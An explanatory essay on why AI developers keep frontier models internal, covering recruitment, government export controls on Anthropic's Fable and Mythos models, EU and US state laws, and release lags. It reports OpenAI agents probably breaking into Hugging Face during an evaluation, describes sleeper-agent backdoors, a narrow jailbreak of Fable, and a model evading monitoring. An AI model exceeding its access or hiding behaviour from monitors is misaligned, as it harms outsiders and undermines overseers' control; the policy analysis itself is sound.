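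The Riemann proof is the clearest advertisement for such access so far. Alpöge solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. An ambitious mathematician could reasonably conclude that a job at Anthropic was worth more than a professorship. But there is little direct evidence that people have chosen an employer for its unreleased models. Researchers also care about pay, colleagues and compute. Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the people Meta was trying to hire asked for as few subordinates and as many GPUs as possible. A developer that moves chips from serving customers to its researchers may therefore find it easier to hire, even if nobody outside knows how good its models are.

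Announcing a powerful internal model can also repel some researchers, because it may persuade them that the company is moving too fast. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills thought their companies should stop training new models entirely.

Automation could let a company hire fewer people and worry less about its public image. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which AI replaces junior staff first, and a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers.

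However, each remaining researcher would matter more. Suppose 1,000 researchers direct $10 billion worth of compute, or $10 million each. If one of them uses it 1 percent better, the company gains $100,000. If only 100 researchers direct the same compute, the same improvement is worth $1 million. The company would hire fewer people but compete harder for the best ones, who would have the most reason to care about the quality of its internal model. Recruitment would stay important for as long as human judgement improved the research, but even the best researchers would add little if AI systems also became better at choosing what to study.

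So far, automation has not stopped developers from hiring. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold while Claude was taking over most of its coding. Many of the new employees may work in sales or support, so this doesn't show that demand for researchers rose as quickly.

### Are warnings a form of marketing?

Developers sometimes announce a model while warning that it is too dangerous to release. Critics have long suspected them of using such warnings as advertising, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the largest version because people might misuse it, for example to write fake news. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

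The critics were right that GPT-2 was less dangerous than the warnings had suggested. That doesn't prove OpenAI was insincere, even if the warnings also helped sales, because the company had said from the start that it was unsure how dangerous the model was and wanted time to find out.

Developers reply that their caution costs them money. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though the company gave no figure. The size of the loss matters because a warning is more credible if the developer loses customers to a rival and still holds the model back. A developer that calls a model dangerous and sells it a month later has given up little, and so has one that didn't have the chips to serve it anyway.

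Some of the evidence of danger also comes from people who have little reason to advertise the models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in to its systems in July 2026, before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Many of the warnings that Mills reported came from employees who feared that executives would put profits before safety. Those employees may own shares and benefit if investors think the models are powerful, but if they wanted to promote the models, they probably wouldn't embarrass their own managers in public.

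People who dismiss such claims as marketing may also ignore a true warning. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also raises this risk, and argues that evidence of real harm would convince more people than a claim about faster research. A commenter on the essay suggested that a company could exploit the public's doubts by spreading fake leaks so that nobody would believe a real one, but he had no firm evidence that any company had done so. Others in the discussion thought that a whistleblower would need documents or examples of the model's work to be believed.

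### Do announcements make developers less secretive?

Announcements reduce secrecy about whether better models exist and what they can achieve at their best. Without them, outsiders in late 2026 would have had much less reason to think that OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models were far ahead of their products in mathematics. But developers can leave out failures, costs and dangerous behaviour. None of the five announcements included a measurement of how much the unreleased model sped up AI research, which is the ability that gives a developer the strongest reason to keep it. Pachocki came closest when he wrote in a footnote that the faster progress in pretraining came mainly from long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly from automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

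An announcement can attract investors and recruits almost as well as a release. Investors need confidence that the company will make money, and recruits can use the model once they join. If a developer can satisfy both without a release, it has less reason to release the model. Customers still can't use it, and independent researchers can't look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to mention. More announcements could leave the public better informed about what AI can do, but also make it easier for developers to withhold their best models.

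## How do governments press developers to restrict release?

After a developer announces a powerful model, government officials may ask or order the developer to limit access, usually for national security reasons. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model that was already on sale.

### Misuse and theft

The security argument for restricting release is that criminals or hostile states could use a model to find flaws in other people's software, and foreign developers could distil it. Keeping the model internal reduces both dangers, but someone could still steal its weights from the developer's servers.

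Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that foreign governments most want to steal internal models. Training a frontier model costs close to $1 billion and takes chips that US export controls are meant to keep from adversaries, so stealing one may be cheaper. A stolen model is also worth more before its release than after. Suppose a foreign developer is four months behind the best public model, which is three months behind the best internal one. Stealing the internal model would gain the developer seven months, compared with four for the public one. If the US developer held its best model back until the public one trailed by nine months, stealing the internal model would gain 13 months.

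Delaney and Acharya doubted that developers were ready for this. RAND, a research organisation, ranks the security of AI companies from SL1, which stops hobby hackers, to SL5, which should withstand the most capable states. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Both incidents show how outsiders can get at things a company meant to keep private, though neither involved stolen weights.

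An intruder could also sabotage a model. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. If a developer used a sabotaged model to help train its successors, the flaw could spread to them. Withholding the model gives little protection against this, and it removes the outside users who might notice something wrong.

Withholding a model gives some protection against theft, because a developer that serves customers has to keep copies of the weights in many data centres, some owned by other companies. A developer that uses a model only internally can keep it in fewer places. Even so, Delaney and Acharya don't ask the government to restrict release. They want it to require more information about internal models, help companies defend them, and use the months before release to let cybersecurity firms find flaws that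 attackers would otherwise find later. They doubt that companies would adopt SL5 security on their own, since isolated networks slow research and a less careful rival could get ahead.

### A locked-down government project

Aschenbrenner took the argument about theft much further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought developers' security was so poor that they were in effect handing their most important research to China. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, after officials concluded that no startup could protect it or be trusted to control it. The leading researchers would move to a secure facility, and their companies might survive as government contractors, much like Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

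Officials would then decide who could use the best model, and they would probably withhold it however much it could earn. No such project had become public by early December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed. The companies still own their models and mostly decide when to sell them, and the main exception lasted 18 days.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals living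 in the United States or working for Anthropic.

Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. It left its other models on sale. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that sorting users by nationality is hard because businesses build models into their own software, so a request that seems to come from an American company may come from one of its foreign employees. The law firm called the case the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

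Commerce cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, meaning to get around its safeguards. Gold reports for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) that the warning came from Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed it with officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). An Amazon spokesman replied that governments often ask the company for security advice. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also one of its suppliers and resellers, so it stood to both gain and lose from the suspension.

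Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Before the launch, testers including the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually. Anthropic argued that developers could release almost nothing if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

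Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Without the government's evidence, outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was.

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models Fable 5* (2026). The more dangerous version came back first because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

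Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to act early against security risks from the two models and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future ones. The government gave up its control over Fable but gained some influence over later releases. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the outcome good news but said the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. He pointed out that the same bureau was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

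### Is using a model an export?

Commerce had imposed the restriction with an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Commerce cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the regulation odd, because Commerce applied it to foreigners of every nationality and didn't explain what military intelligence agencies would do with the models.

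Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. Under US rules, someone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner is exporting it. But people who use Fable send requests and get answers, and never see the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

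Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If that reasoning is right, Commerce could restrict foreign employees who handle Anthropic's weights, but not foreign customers in the United States who only ask Claude questions.

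A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. Anthropic had objected to the requirement but obeyed it within hours. So a government can use a doubtful power effectively if the company it targets would rather negotiate than fight.

### The vetting process

The White House had already planned a gentler way to review models. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the suspension. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with three main steps:

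- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

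The order rules out using this process to require licences for new models. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, a 30-day wait would put a developer's released models about 1.2 points behind where they could have been, and a 90-day wait would put them 3.7 points behind.

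Officials finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They presented it to AI companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that those present agreed to it, but that the White House would not publish the thresholds or name the trusted partners. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

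According to partial leaks reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models. That omission is a large gap because, if open-weight models keep following closed ones as closely as they have, anyone will soon be able to download a model with abilities like those of a covered model, without any review under the framework.

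Secrecy may make the tests harder to cheat, but it also makes the government's decisions hard to challenge. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result. A small developer that officials hadn't briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the rules.

The government was also testing models under separate agreements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI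 models* notes, and it depends on companies agreeing to be tested.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but withheld it from the public, saying it wanted to keep hackers from misusing it. It gave access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access too, according to an AFP report in Arab News. It planned to learn from the testers before releasing the model widely.

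This closely resembles the process in Trump's order, in which the government and some trusted partners use a model before everyone else. But outsiders can't tell whether the National Security Agency had designated Argon as a covered model or Google was following its agreement with CAISI. They also can't tell how much the government influenced the decision. Google might have started with cybersecurity experts anyway, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April, before the order and the suspension.

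### Other tools and their limits

US officials have several other ways to press a developer. Most affect who can use a model outside the company rather than what its own researchers do with it.

| Tool | What officials can do | Main weakness | Effect on internal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for using a model | Bar foreign users | Users never receive the weights, so it may not be an export | Can shut out foreign staff |
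| Export control on weights | Stop a developer from sending a model abroad | The government withdrew the only general rule | Limits the use of foreign data centres |
| Secrecy order | Forbid an inventor to disclose an invention | Applies to patent applications | Almost none |
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company | Most customers are private | None directly |
| Informal request | Ask a developer to limit a release | The developer can refuse | None |
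| Voluntary vetting | Test a model before release | The developer can decline to take part | None |

The Biden administration issued the general rule on weights in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and said it had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review notes that the rescission left the Commerce Department without the category in which it could have listed Anthropic's models a year later. But the rule was better suited to preventing theft than to restricting release, because it covered the weights themselves, which a developer doesn't send to anyone when it sells access through an API.

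Governments also have an older tool, the secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks that disclosing it would harm national security, and it can renew the order every year. In principle, an order could cover a new training method or chip design. However, AI developers protect many of their best methods by keeping them secret, which doesn't require a patent. A secrecy order also wouldn't normally stop a developer from selling access to a model, because customers can't see how the developer trained it.

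The US government has also used procurement for nearly the opposite purpose, to press a developer to allow more uses of its model. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The designation meant that military contractors would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. The company sued, and a federal judge called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". Anthropic still grew extremely fast that spring, which suggests that losing government contracts is a weak threat to a company with so many private customers.

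An informal request can work better than any of these if the company believes that something worse might follow. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, as the government had requested. OpenAI complied but said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". It might have agreed anyway, but two weeks earlier it had seen what could happen to a developer whose model worried officials.

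### Officials who want models released

Many of the same officials want American companies to sell their models quickly. Trump's June order makes it policy to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it might make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

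Foreign sales are part of that competition, and restrictions put them at risk. After the June suspension, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that British customers had lost access and that this raised the question of technological sovereignty. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that he also mentioned his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. If allies expect the US government to cut off their access without warning, they have a reason to pay for alternatives, and US developers will lose sales.

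Government agencies want to use the models themselves. The June order tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, to other agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Pentagon wants access on its own terms, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. These demands push developers to share their models, but a release restricted to chosen users would satisfy them.

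Governments may also fear that one company will become too powerful if it alone can use the best AI. But they can supervise the company or take over the model instead of forcing a public release. US courts also rarely force a company to sell to its competitors. So far, the US government has shown more interest in seeing models early than in making developers sell them.

### Hiding progress from the state

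A developer that expects officials to interfere may tell them less. The warning that led to the June suspension concerned Fable, a model that Amazon could test. Outsiders can't find a jailbreak in a model that only the developer's staff can use. The voluntary vetting process also depends on a planned release, because the government gets up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners do. If the developer doesn't plan to give the model to partners, the 30 days never start. The developer can ask officials about a model under development, but it doesn't have to.

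Whether hiding a breakthrough is worth the risk depends on how officials would react if they found out. Suppose a developer that reports a breakthrough has a 20 percent chance of being held up for three months, which makes the expected delay about 18 days. If officials would halt a developer for a full year after learning it had deceived them, hiding the breakthrough shortens the expected delay only if the chance of discovery is below 5 percent. A developer could rarely be that confident, because employees, suppliers and intelligence agencies could all reveal the secret.

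Secrecy also makes a model harder to secure. Delaney and Acharya argue that no company knows as much as the government about defending against foreign states. A developer that wants the government's help protecting its weights has to explain what it is protecting. It could tell a few officials but not the public, which is what Kokotajlo expects. The government could then influence the model's release without the public knowing the model exists.

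### Restricting sales but not research

Keeping a model off the market addresses part of the problem if officials fear hackers or foreign competitors, but not if they fear that automated AI research will move too fast to control, because the developer can still use the model internally. OpenAI's staff could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol in their research while most customers waited. The restriction might also free some chips for research, though customers who fall back on an older model need chips too.

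The June letter was unusual because it restricted who could use the new models inside Anthropic. Foreign staff needed a licence unless they were lawful US residents. If a model doubles each researcher's pace, and a third of the researchers lose access and go back to working unaided, the company's overall pace falls by about 17 percent. The affected staff at Anthropic would have lost less, because they could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Commerce appears to have restricted internal research as a side effect of controlling exports, since it let American staff use the models for any research.

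The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September deals more directly with internal models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agree to monitor models during training as well as after deployment. They also promise to prevent models from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access. In December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

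The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as self-policing. It calls for closer monitoring of companies' internal models but doesn't limit how much research companies do with them. Delaney and Acharya would go further and let the government oversee any internal model that is dangerous enough. They compare AI developers to laboratories that have to follow safety rules when they handle dangerous germs, even if they never sell anything to the public.

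## Do laws make internal use cheaper than release?

Product safety laws usually apply once a company puts something on the market. If AI laws work the same way, a developer can avoid or postpone the costs of testing, disclosure and liability by keeping a model internal. Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable models may then stay where oversight is weakest.

By withholding a model, a developer saves the difference between the cost of meeting legal requirements for release and the cost of meeting those for internal use. Suppose the law requires $20 million worth of testing and paperwork before a release. Withholding the model saves the full $20 million if the law requires nothing before internal use, but only $5 million if it requires $15 million worth of the same work by then.

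Withholding a model also removes some liability, because customers who never used it can't sue over it, and criminals can't misuse it without access. But the developer is still responsible for what its own systems do, and it can harm outsiders without selling them anything. For example, OpenAI's agents probably broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as Claude and the GPT series, since 2 August 2025. The act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with software, tools and permissions. It covers companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

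Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent has arguably put a system into service. But the duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks applies to the most capable models rather than systems, and it may not apply here because the developer hasn't placed the agent's underlying model on the market in any ordinary sense.

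Pistillo argues that the act could cover the model anyway, based on Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and access to chips to do research, so this would cover nearly every internally deployed model. However, the recital exempts a developer's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service, as long as people's rights are unaffected. A developer could claim this exemption for a model that only does research, and a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product.

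The act also exempts models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It is unclear whether automated AI research qualifies, because the act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research and defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that improves the training of commercial models. He acknowledges problems with this test, because scientific research can be enormous in scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a purely scientific finding about AI may end up in a product.

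Kwon and Casper also think the act covers most internal models, but they expect regulators to learn little about them. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. The code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when the model goes on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper think regulators would mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. If regulators also applied Recital 97 to the code, developers would have to file the detailed report for internal models too, and withholding a model would reduce their compliance work very little.

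Keeping an internal model away from a developer's European offices may not be enough to avoid the act, which also covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. For example, the act could apply to a model in California if staff in Paris worked with research results it had produced.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both laws place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

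A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, and California's definition is nearly identical. In New York, this includes letting selected organisations use the model, unless they get access mainly to evaluate it. To avoid the report, a developer would have to withhold the model from partners as well as the public.

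A model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report, but both laws still require a large developer to:

- publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- explain in that framework how it reviews those risks when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- send the state a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months;
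- report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

California is more flexible about the schedule for the summaries. A developer there can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, whereas New York's regulator has to agree to the change (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They have to identify themselves and their main owners, but they don't have to name their internal models.

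Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how long staff use a model, how many of them use it or how much the company relies on its work. A developer could therefore use a model for months before deciding that its use had become extensive. The laws also handle gradual changes poorly. A company usually releases a product in distinct versions, but its staff can retrain an internal model every day without making any one change large enough to report.

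| Law | What triggers the main public or regulatory report | Duties for a model that is never released | In force from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Placing on the market" | Disputed | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Access for a third party | Framework, risk summaries and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
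| New York's RAISE Act | Access for a third party | The same, plus registration of the company | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would favour internal use more clearly. It would prohibit developers that don't comply from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as access "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition would not affect a developer that had no plans to release its model. Officials could request the code and weights of an internal model, but they would first have to know it existed.

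### The developers' own policies

Frontier developers also have their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Pistillo notes that in 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included thresholds for automating AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI tracked whether a system could speed up AI research, and Google DeepMind tracked whether it could make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model can cross any of these thresholds before outsiders have used it.

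OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for "High" capabilities and during development for the more dangerous "Critical" ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a review of the company's safety case before an external launch, and extended this to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to protect a dangerous model's weights whether or not the model was on sale.

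Internal use can still begin after much less testing than a release. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test whether Mythos Preview behaved as intended before staff began using it widely. Outside evaluators alone had three weeks to test GPT-5 before its launch.

The state laws give these policies some legal force, since a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. But the developer writes that framework itself, so if it fears a fine for breaking its promises, it can promise less about internal use. In New York, it can make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

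### What would a developer save?

California's and New York's laws add little to the burden of releasing a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California accepts the system cards that frontier developers already publish, and New York does too. A developer in New York can publish the required report on the day it releases the model, so the law doesn't impose a waiting period.

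Even a much more expensive requirement would matter little compared with lost sales. Suppose Anthropic would save $20 million by withholding a model but lose 1 percent of its $68 billion run rate. That is $680 million a year in revenue, or about $550 million after serving costs. At about $1.5 million a day, the lost profit would exceed the legal saving within two weeks. Withholding the model would also free some chips for research, but it would do so with or without the law.

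Fines in the two states are smaller still. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. In the example, a developer withholding its model would lose $1 million in profit in about 16 hours. A developer that cared only about money would rather release the model and pay the fine than withhold the model, although openly breaking the law could lose it customers and political support.

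The EU's fines are large enough to affect a developer's plans. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue is about $138 million for 2025 and about $1 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. But a developer that finds EU rules too burdensome can delay a release in Europe and sell the model everywhere else. Meta did this in 2024 with Llama models that could process images. It released them in other countries but not in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

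A waiting period could cost a developer more than paperwork or fines. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, so a 30-day wait would have used up nearly a third of GPT-5's time as the company's newest model. If the wait were three months, a developer might not release a model at all and sell its successor instead. If the wait applied only to releases, the developer could still use the unreleased model for research the whole time.

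### Has a developer withheld a model for this reason?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave reasons other than avoiding oversight for restricting models in 2026, mainly the danger of misuse and government requests. These explanations are weak evidence of their motives, because a company that withheld a model to avoid oversight would be unlikely to admit it.

Mythos Preview provides better evidence. Anthropic gave cybersecurity partners access to the model in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Because the partners were third parties, this probably counted as deployment under the law, unless they were mainly evaluating the model. Anthropic also published a system card with detailed test results. It therefore did most of the disclosure work that a general release would have required, but still kept the model from the public. Avoiding a transparency report was probably not one of its reasons.

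The legal saving could still affect a close decision. If a model is expensive to serve and only slightly better than the one on sale, a developer may expect so little profit from releasing it that even modest legal costs matter. Such a model would also be easy to withhold without anyone noticing.

### Rules for internal use

If developers had to run the same tests before extensive internal use as before release, they would save almost nothing on testing by withholding a model. The requirement might also shorten the lag between internal use and release, since much of the testing would be done before staff began using the model. But waiting for the tests would slow research, so developers would have a reason to put them off by continuing to describe a model as experimental.

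One option Kwon and Casper describe is to base the duty on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or work with access to sensitive infrastructure. A developer would then gain less by calling the model experimental, but regulators would have to trust the developer's description of the work. A limit on the total compute a model could use for inference before testing would be easier to check. But it could miss a dangerous model that uses little compute and restrict a harmless one that uses a lot.

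The effect of any such rule also depends on how likely officials are to discover a violation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If officials had a 10 percent chance of discovering a violation, a $1 million fine would cost a developer $100,000 on average, which is less than many companies would spend on the tests.

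Kwon and Casper mention a stronger penalty, which is to block a developer from releasing anything until its internal use complies with the rules. This would work well against a company that depends on sales, but it would do little to a developer that had saved enough money to stop selling during an intelligence explosion, when its internal use would be most dangerous.

### Does disclosure leak research secrets?

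Developers can object that reports on internal use would help their rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept that some details are sensitive. A report that links several internal models could reveal a new pretraining run long before the resulting model is released, and a description of how staff use a model could give competitors new ideas. If a developer disclosed that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, its rivals might move theirs too. Details of the developer's monitoring could also help an attacker, or the model itself, avoid detection.

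One proposal is for developers to publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or independent evaluators under confidentiality agreements. New York's law already lets a developer remove trade secrets from its published documents if it explains the kind of information removed and keeps the full version for five years. The law also requires the state to restrict which officials see reports on internal use, and it exempts those reports from public records requests.

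These protections weaken the leakage objection but don't remove it. New York's regulator can pass the summaries to other government bodies, and each extra copy is another target for spies. The summaries may contain few secrets, but officials also learn little from them. Kwon and Casper note that regulators could also require the underlying test data, which would make the reports much more useful to officials and to anyone who steals them.

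Developers already accept some of this risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic has also published its estimate of how much Mythos Preview increased its staff's productivity, and OpenAI has published its pretraining scores. But developers can choose to disclose facts that help them attract investors or influence policy, whereas a legal duty would also cover facts they would rather hide. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models. Rivals would value that information too, because they could learn from it how far behind they were and in which fields.

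## How far ahead are internal models?

Developers rarely publish when their staff began using a model, so outsiders have to estimate the lag before release from announcements, system cards and press reports. These sources give a rough idea of how long customers wait for a new model, but a much poorer idea of how much better it is than the one they already have.

### Known lags

Each interval in the table starts at the earliest public evidence that a model existed or that staff were using it. Dates marked as inferred come from indirect evidence, such as a news report that mentions the model before its release.

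| Model | Start | General release | Lag | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announced in February 2019 | November 2019 | About 9 months | Developer |
| GPT-4 | Inside OpenAI from about September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months | Start inferred from a rough figure; release from developer |
| o3 | Previewed on 20 December 2024 | April 2025, in a different version | About 4 months | Developer |
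| GPT-5 | With outside evaluators by mid-July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 3 weeks | Start inferred; release from developer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use from 24 February 2026 | None; Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks to Fable 5 | Dates from developer; match inferred |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In heavy internal use by 15 July 2026 | None known; Claude Fable 5.1, of 1 September 2026, may match it | At least 7 weeks | Start and match inferred |
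| GPT-6 Astra | In existence by 14 August 2026 | Phased, from 3 September 2026 | At least 20 days | Start inferred; release from developer |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September 2026 | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks to GPT-6.2 | Start inferred; later release from developer |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 | Still unreleased in late November | At least 8 weeks | Start inferred |

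The examples of GPT-2, GPT-4 and o3 show only that release delays of several months are not new. GPT-2 could not do useful AI research, so OpenAI can't have held it back to keep an automated researcher for itself.

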